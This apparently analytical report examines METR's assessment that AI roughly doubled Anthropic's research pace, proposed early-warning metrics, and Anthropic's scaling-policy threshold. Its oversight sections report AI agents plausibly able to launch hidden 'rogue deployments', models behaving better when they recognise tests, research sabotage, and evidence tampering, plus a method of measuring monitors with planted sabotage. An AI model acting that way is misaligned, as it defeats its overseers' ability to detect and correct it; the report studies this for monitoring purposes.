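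The baseline is another weakness, since a slow start makes any later pace look fast. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If that pace was a quarter below normal for the industry, then 1.9 times that pace is only about 1.4 times normal. A calculation that includes all developers' models reportedly gives about 1.4x. That could mean that Anthropic was catching up from a slow start, or that it has sped up while its rivals have not. Mother Jones reports that research OpenAI later published on its own models found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the companies' current paces in points a year rather than their acceleration factors, since each factor depends on that company's earlier pace.

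The AECI also favours work that is easy to grade, with answers that a program or a language model can mark. Much research is what METR calls "messy", with no agreed answer. Developers can train models on easily graded tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, so one would expect models to improve fastest on those tasks. METR also mentioned overfitting, in which models improve more on the benchmarks than at the work the benchmarks stand for. A model could gain many AECI points this way without getting better at deciding which experiment to run.

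Other errors would make the estimate too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, lists signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and cases in which AECI growth had understated real-world effects. A straight line through the whole year would miss an increase near its end. I see no good way to work out from public data how far these errors offset each other, so METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is a better guide than the narrower interval.

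### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tried to divide Anthropic's progress between computing power, data and better algorithms. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Training compute could have been growing quickly, but if it grew at the same rate in both periods, it contributed equally to both slopes and can't explain the difference between them.

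This rules out only one of the ways money can speed up progress. A company can also hire more researchers or give them more chips for experiments, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution then grew. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but it said it had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff could not agree on a figure. The 1.9x figure is an average over a year, so the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7x speedup from AI alone may combine a yearly average with a share that applied only at the end of the year.

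METR learned that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting staff, who still direct the work, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that this could change soon.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data, but said it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This finding deserves less weight than the estimate of current speed, because METR's understanding changed several times in 11 weeks and might well change again, and because the interviews left out some topics that might have revealed a bottleneck.

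### Why METR gave little weight to the 12x reports

The staff estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain was double what employees had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. It came partly from informal emoji polls on the workplace chat service Slack. METR considered the answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR objected that employees had put little effort into them and that one person's productivity differs from a company's speed.

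Under the second objection, 12x and 2x could both be true, because AI does nothing to shorten training runs and other waiting. If the work that AI makes 12 times as fast used to take up 55% of a project, the whole project now takes about half as long. Some of the extra work is also worth less. Brinsa reports that a researcher told METR that staff now try many ideas they would have dropped when each one took a day or two to code. Those ideas were presumably less promising than the ones they pursued.

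Other surveys show a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. One strong reading of this result is that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely. An emoji vote leaves even more room for interpretation than this poll, which used a carefully worded question.

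Records of what people produced are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic, if each line of code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double the pace of progress unless the supply of chips for experiments kept up.

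METR gave the surveys some weight, concluding that they were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This is a modest claim, since they would also be consistent with quite different figures.

### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. The public version contains METR's main conclusions about risk, a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and notes wherever a redaction affected a conclusion. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

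The assessment's central weakness is that much of the case for 2x depends on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen, because the benchmark scores alone are compatible with an acceleration of 1.1x. Other experts who doubt the estimate can't repeat the analysis with different assumptions or identify any step where METR went wrong.

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drives the speedup risks showing other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one, since if faster AI research is dangerous, helping more developers speed up makes matters worse. But it is a better reason to withhold methods than results. A new training technique would help a competitor a great deal, while a rough estimate of how much progress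 came from algorithms and how much from hiring would probably help far less, and would give the public much of the information it needs. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence concerns methods and how much concerns results. Commercial sensitivity could justify withholding even more, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time later that month.

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but it is harder to allow for Anthropic's control over what information METR received. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic could not change an unwelcome finding. However, a company that supplies the scores, answers the questions and refuses some requests can mislead an evaluator, even by accident. There is no public evidence that this happened, but publishing the full report would not rule it out.

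Congress could subpoena the evidence from Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this idea, which he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper, and argues that Congress should see the full report and whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the subject. Legislators could read the material in confidence, which would answer much of McCandlish's worry about rivals, and they could demand the data that Anthropic withheld from METR. They could start with the full report, which METR has already written for readers outside the company.

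A subpoena would give Congress the evidence but would not settle what it means. METR's staff read it for weeks, with help from the people who produced it, and still disagreed with each other. Congress would need its own technical advisers to do better, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A subpoena would still be an improvement, because the only people who can now check METR's reasoning work for the company METR assessed.

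### Whether METR is independent enough

Mother Jones reports that critics think METR may be a poor check on Anthropic because it relies on the company's cooperation. They cited no hidden payment or suppressed finding. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one of the report's co-authors during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its policy to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the work. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR had said in May that some of its staff were socially close to people who work at AI companies.

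Anthropic compares outside evaluators to bank examiners. The comparison makes the present arrangement sound more independent than it is, because examiners don't need a bank's invitation. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody mentions it.

However, METR's findings do not look like an attempt to please Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR could also have been biased toward a high estimate, since many people in its field already worried about runaway AI and some would have felt vindicated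 by one. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their view.

### How quickly outside monitoring can work

The assessment took 12 weeks from the first day of work to publication. If Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace, it made almost six months of earlier-pace progress in that time. Training of Model 4, and probably of Model 3, ended while METR was still investigating. As an early warning, a report of this kind is therefore out of date by the time it is published. If the alarm turns out to be false, though, the direct harm is small, since the work takes only a small team's time, some hours of help from Anthropic's staff and some risk of leaks.

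Permanent access could shorten the delay. Three weeks before the report came out, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says this followed negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

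These terms are better than those METR had in September. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, let Anthropic review and edit the draft, and then approved the final text. The new terms may also allow fewer redactions than the November assessment did, although that depends heavily on how Anthropic interprets "narrowly defined". The design of the models remains off limits, which could hide some of the improvements that make research faster. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, and those on its lowest tier of access need its approval to publish at all. No law yet requires Anthropic to give METR access, so the company could withdraw it when the findings were most inconvenient.

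## Which measures could give early warning

METR's inspection of Anthropic took 12 weeks, which is slow for a warning. Developers already record much of what an inspector would want to know, and they could report some of it every month. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of this kind. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily research work, and four from a company's budget, staffing and rules. Outsiders can test released models and roughly estimate headcount and computing budgets, but they need the developer's cooperation for nearly everything else.

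### Tests of research ability

One proposed measure is AI's score on research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper or choosing which idea to test. Scores can rise before a company gives AI real research work, so they offer an early sign. But most existing tests cover software engineering, answers can leak into training data, and a test that models have nearly mastered can't measure further progress.

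*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons on 20 November. METR has models attempt tasks that people have also done, and works out the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. The update added more open-ended tasks, and others that would probably take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

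On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that models can finish kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR had included a similar exercise among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5, which it could access for 10 business days.

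Longer tasks make the measurement expensive. Suppose METR wants 30 tasks and three people to attempt each one. If each task takes an hour, that is 90 hours of work, or $13,500 at $150 an hour. If each takes 40 hours, it is 3,600 hours and $540,000. An evaluator can save money by estimating how long the tasks take people, but errors in the estimates carry over into the time horizons. Long projects are also harder to mark. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that goals in real workplaces may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

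A test also needs some tasks that the model fails, or nobody can tell how far the model's ability extends. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's earlier set, and Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, time horizons would be eight times as long after six months instead of 2.8 times, and that difference would still fit inside Opus 4.6's interval. Comparisons between models are more reliable than single scores because some errors affect all models alike. But an early warning depends on the newest models, which are the hardest to measure.

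METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 of human work. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest has no maximum score, so the measure could still track progress after models had mastered every pass-or-fail task, but it covers only one narrow project.

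Chan and colleagues also propose comparing AI alone, people alone and the two together on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as people working with AI, that would suggest people were adding little. These trials require expensive experts and are becoming harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer has a clear meaning.

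Another measure is the computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. If that amount halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. A large, lasting increase in the rate of efficiency gains would be direct evidence of faster progress, but it would not show whether AI was the cause. Efficiency could also improve without the best models getting better.

### Spending, working time and surveys

Finance departments already have the figures for the capital share of R&D spending:

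capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100.

If AI takes over people's work, spending should shift from salaries to computing. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on computing has a capital share of 75%, ignoring other costs. If it doubles its computing budget to pay for larger training runs, the share rises to 86%, even if AI is doing no more of the research than before.

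A breakdown of computing power by use would help separate these cases. Chan and colleagues suggest distinguishing training, experiments, agents that work for the company's own staff, and services for customers. If these internal agents take a growing share, particularly relative to customer services, research is probably becoming more automated. The breakdown would also reveal much about a company's strategy, so developers are unlikely to publish it in detail.

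Time-tracking software could show how researchers divide their days. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss any thinking done away from the screen, and employees may object to it. Review hours also need to be compared with the amount of work reviewed. Suppose a team spends 20 hours reviewing 100 pieces of AI-written code, or 12 minutes each. If output grows to 800 pieces and review time doubles, each piece gets only three minutes, even though the software records more time spent on oversight.

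Staff surveys cost little, but the 12x productivity claims at Anthropic show how unreliable they can be. Differences between teams may be more useful than the overall average. If capabilities researchers report much larger gains than safety researchers, and both groups exaggerate similarly, the gap still suggests that safety work is falling behind. A second survey would ask how much AI influenced major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Companies could add these questions to their existing approval forms, though researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI.

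Headcount could give false reassurance. It should fall if AI replaces researchers, but until then people may become more valuable because they do the work that still limits overall progress. A company could keep hiring until shortly before it needed far fewer people. A list of what AI may do without human approval could change earlier, since a company that follows its own rules has to give permission before an agent can launch a training run alone. But a rule requiring approval is of little use if people approve everything without reading it.

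### Why more code may bring little extra research

Suppose a team's chips can run 20 experiments a week, and its researchers can write the code for 20. AI then lets them write code for 160. The chips can still run only 20, so the team gains little except a wider choice of experiments. If people don't choose much better from a longer list, the success rate might rise from 10% to 11%. The last column shows what happens if AI later becomes good at choosing.

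| Each week | Before AI | AI writes the code | AI also chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments ready to run | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| Experiments run | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| Successful experiments | 2 | 2.2 | 5 |

Code output first rises eightfold while research speeds up by 10%. Then research more than doubles in speed while code output stays the same. Anyone who tracked only code output would raise a false alarm at the first change and miss the second. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have this problem. If a single human task, such as setting the direction of research, holds back progress, automating it could speed everything up while barely changing the measures.

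### What companies already publish

The share of code that AI writes, about 80% at Anthropic, has the weakness shown in the example, and it doesn't show whether people write less code. If staff write 100 lines a day, as before, and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80%. The share also has little room left to rise, so it will be of little use for detecting future acceleration.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research, including work other than coding, that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Even if that 26% now took no time, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast unless AI also helped with the rest. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so looser or stricter ratings could move the index even if the work stayed the same. Outsiders could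 check for this by rating a random sample of the same work.

OpenAI's more detailed figures show why success rates are more useful than milestones. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also from OpenAI, estimated that agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. An AI system may therefore complete some tasks that would take a person several days and still fail most tasks that would take a few hours. Naam bases his case for slower forecasts partly on these data.

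Some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI warned. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for inference and serving systems, which run finished models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each task, the overall rate would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved. The overall rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegate harder work as agents get better. OpenAI could partly correct for these changes by publishing an overall rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

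OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. Yet OpenAI's models have improved only a little faster than the industry's usual pace. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts OpenAI's internal ECI progress at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

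One would expect this pattern if something other than coding limits progress. But most of the growth in agent use came after May, and research done since then may not have reached a finished model yet.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the history of its pretraining perplexity and proposed using this measure to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It might show a recent acceleration sooner because a developer can calculate it during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, long before release. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same text, and perplexity would miss improvements from later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

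OpenAI's account of where its ideas came from may be the most useful evidence on the last bottleneck. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. A few recollections are weak evidence, but they concern the step that held research back in the example. In the same report, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, but that preference is much less informative about who has the ideas.

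### Whether oversight and safety work keep pace

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. OpenAI's staff recorded 77% more work on safety and alignment in September than in January, which TechRadar attributes to both hiring and staff moving from other work. But working hours measure effort rather than how many of the agents' mistakes people catch, and the amount of agent work to check has grown several times over.

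A more direct method is to randomly sample AI-written code and analysis, look for defects, and record whether a person had reviewed the work and how long each defect went unnoticed. If serious defects become more common, or more of them get through review, oversight is not keeping up with the AI's work. Companies would need to know which parts AI had written and agree on what counts as a defect, which is easier for code than for a research paper.

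AI agents may cause harm deliberately as well as through carelessness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. Developers test models for such tendencies, but models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Counting real attempts to sabotage research avoids this difficulty, but the count includes only the attempts the company detects.

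A company can estimate how much AI sabotage it misses by telling an AI system to attempt sabotage in a copy of its research environment and measuring how often its monitors notice. If the monitors catch 40% of these planted attempts and the company records 20 real ones, it might estimate that about 50 took place. If a year later the monitors catch 75% of planted attempts and the company records 30 real ones, the estimate falls to 40, even though the recorded number rose. The method assumes that spontaneous sabotage is as easy to detect as instructed sabotage. If models hide their own attempts more carefully, the real numbers are higher.

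There should also be tests of AI ability in safety research, because most existing tests focus on software engineering and give little information about whether safety work is keeping up.

### Which measures change first

Leading measures change before capability progress speeds up, coincident ones change at about the same time, and lagging ones change afterwards. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures only show automation that has already happened. These measures may still give some warning of faster capability progress, because a company can automate research months before the results appear in a finished model. Agent use, for instance, lags behind automation but may rise before capability progress speeds up.

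| Timing | Measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Tests of research judgement, source of new ideas, permission lists, computing power for internal agents | False alarm, if another step still limits research |
| Coincident | Efficiency gains, pretraining perplexity, index scores of unreleased models | Too few models to establish a trend quickly |
| Lagging | Index scores of released models, headcount, defects found after use | Missed alarm, because the evidence arrives too late |

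Capital share is a leading measure only when it rises because of agents rather than training runs. Sabotage attempts and review failures don't fit this order because they can become dangerous at any speed of research.

### The smallest useful set

An outside body that received all 14 measures every month would spend most of its time cleaning data. It could drop staff surveys, headcount and AI's share of code because they are too easy to misread, and time tracking because it is intrusive. It could also drop capital share, since a breakdown of computing power would provide most of the same information. The following set would probably be enough.

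| Information | How often |
|---|---|
| Index scores, pretraining perplexity and training compute for each new internal model | When training ends |
| Computing power by use | Monthly |
| Fixed tests of research judgement, and interviews about where the main ideas came from | Quarterly |
| Detection rate for planted sabotage, and defects in a random sample of AI work | Quarterly |
| Serious sabotage attempts, and new permissions for AI to act without approval | Within days |

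Chan and colleagues also recommend including two of these items, sabotage attempts and the breakdown of computing power, in confidential reports to governments. The index scores and tests are there because a government that saw only rising agent use couldn't tell whether the agents were accomplishing anything.

The body should respond to a single unusual figure with questions and reserve a full inspection for cases where two different kinds of evidence agree. A measure that gives a false signal in 10% of months has a 72% chance of giving at least one in a year. If a second, independent measure with the same error rate must agree in the same month, the chance falls to 11%. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real measures are not fully independent. For example, a new model can raise both agent use and test scores. Waiting for agreement would also delay some true alarms, which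 is a reason to keep inspections cheap and require little evidence to start one.

If companies sent their monthly figures within two weeks, the oldest information in a report would be about six weeks old, half the time METR's assessment took. Someone would still have to check the figures, since a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated. Chip purchases and electricity bills would show roughly how much computing power the company had, but only its internal job records would show how much of that power agents used.

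This access has some precedent. For a report in the spring, METR obtained nonpublic information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their models internally. Staffing may be a harder problem. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that limited capacity can delay METR's measurements of public models or force it to skip some. Monthly reports from four companies would add a great deal of work.

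## Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research and what followed when it was met

Monthly figures are most useful to a company that has decided in advance how to respond to them. Anthropic began to do this in October 2024, when it added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. On 10 November 2026, it disclosed in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the current version of this threshold. Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down.

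### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

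- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate is the higher of two figures: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
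- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years' progress in one year is therefore an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold. That is three triplings instead of one, so researchers have to improve algorithms three times as fast as usual.

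Anthropic has had trouble wording the threshold. Version 3.0, in February, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged in its update log that this could be read as doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July.

The July revision dealt with the case where AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 index points a year to five as the easy gains ran out, but AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the steady trend may continue without speeding up. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch the start of an intelligence explosion. But the company would owe half its progress to AI, and might find that work as hard to supervise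 as it would be if progress were speeding up. Anthropic conceded in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Keeping that commitment would have required Anthropic to stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone.

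Anthropic's own list for automated research includes ambitious security research projects and regular tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies. The company also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including misconduct by employees or AI systems. It wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It will publish the results in risk reports, which at least one outside party will review.

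The industry list is much more demanding. A developer would have to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer would also have to show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and allow for the possibility that AI systems had tampered with the evidence.

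Much of Anthropic's own list overlaps with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The main penalty for missing these goals is reputational. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic expects falling short to "reflect poorly" on it.

A promise to delay survives, but it depends on what competitors are doing.

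| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
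| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the first two leave out, and it describes the most likely of the three situations in a close race. Anthropic could still choose to stop, and wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. It also admitted that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in, since rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

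Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but any developer can make it about the others, and if all of them do, nobody stops. It also doesn't explain why the policy itself treats measures that Anthropic controls completely, such as its logging and security, as goals without deadlines.

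### From a low risk to a threshold met

Anthropic and METR took the following positions over nine months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's first risk report | The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low |
| May | METR's review of that report | The report does not adequately support this conclusion |
| August | Anthropic's second risk report | The risk is low, and AI research has sped up by less than a factor of two |
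| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5x, but no sustained doubling |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
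| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In its May review, METR objected to the staff survey on which the February report relied. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one and, more seriously, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because it was supported by METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. METR then wrote an updated version of the review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and did not withdraw the finding.

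By August the evidence was weaker still. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, describes Anthropic as less sure of its "low" rating because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests, so it had to rely more on signs of how fast its research was going. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two".

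METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It found that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR employee Ajeya Cotra took METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published a day after the assessment, though she was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

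### Telling 1.97 from two

The difference between 1.97 and two is far too small to measure. If other estimates have about the same proportional uncertainty as METR's 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x), and one ignores all other evidence, the chance that progress has really doubled is roughly as follows.

| Estimated acceleration | Chance that the true figure is at least 2x |
|---|---|
| 1.5x | 4% |
| 1.7x | 15% |
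| 1.97x | 46% |
| 2.3x | 81% |
| 2.6x | 95% |

A company that waited for 95% confidence would not act until its estimate reached 2.6x. One that acted at 1.7x would usually act too early, which is a minor problem if the action is better logging but a serious one if it is halting training. A single threshold at 2x suits neither action. Anthropic's policy raises the possibility of earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but the company has not yet set any for automated research.

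The baseline is an even bigger problem than the measurement. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year, then a burst of hiring raised this to 15 in 2025 and help from AI raised it to 20 in 2026. Progress has doubled from the original pace. But if the 15-point pace lasted for three generations of models without much help from AI, it becomes the baseline. The acceleration is then only 1.33x, and the company would have to reach 30 points a year to meet the threshold.

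Anthropic faced a similar question about how much AI had contributed to the speed-up of 2025. In August it was fairly confident that other causes had produced the speed-up, but it also believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Its judgement about AI's contribution in 2025 affects the threshold for 2026, and the people making that judgement work for the company the threshold applies to.

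Anthropic asks only whether it is "plausible" that AI caused much of the current acceleration. This low standard of proof is one of the policy's better features. Even METR found no decisive evidence for AI's share, so a threshold that required proof might never trigger any action.

### Why the two November statements are compatible

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and wrote in its system card that it did not believe the model had met the threshold. The next day it told investors in an amendment that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Unlike the card, which covers only the finished model, the amendment covers the pace of progress across several models, including some that don't exist yet.

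A company could honestly write both statements. Suppose its models used to gain 12 points a year, and gained 21 over the year ending with its latest release, an acceleration of 1.75x. Based on early results from the next two models, its researchers expect a gain of 26 points in the coming year, or about 2.2x. The released model has not doubled the rate of progress, but the company expects the rate to double, which is enough to meet the threshold under the policy. A model that could replace the company's research staff would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so.

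Counting expectations is sensible because waiting for observed evidence is slow. Anthropic warned investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". In its original filing of 26 October, it had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation without seeing it. Zinner points out that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and that the amendment doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic could give METR a dated forecast and let METR publish in six months whether it came true. That would reveal little to competitors and give Anthropic a reason to forecast carefully.

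The reliance on future models may also affect when outside review is required. Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that hide important information. It defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold, so if no current model has, the threshold can be met without triggering this requirement. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead is broader, since it also covers models that the company "will imminently develop".

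### What Anthropic had changed by 12 November

Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the amendment that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. It promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more soon on how far its research had accelerated.

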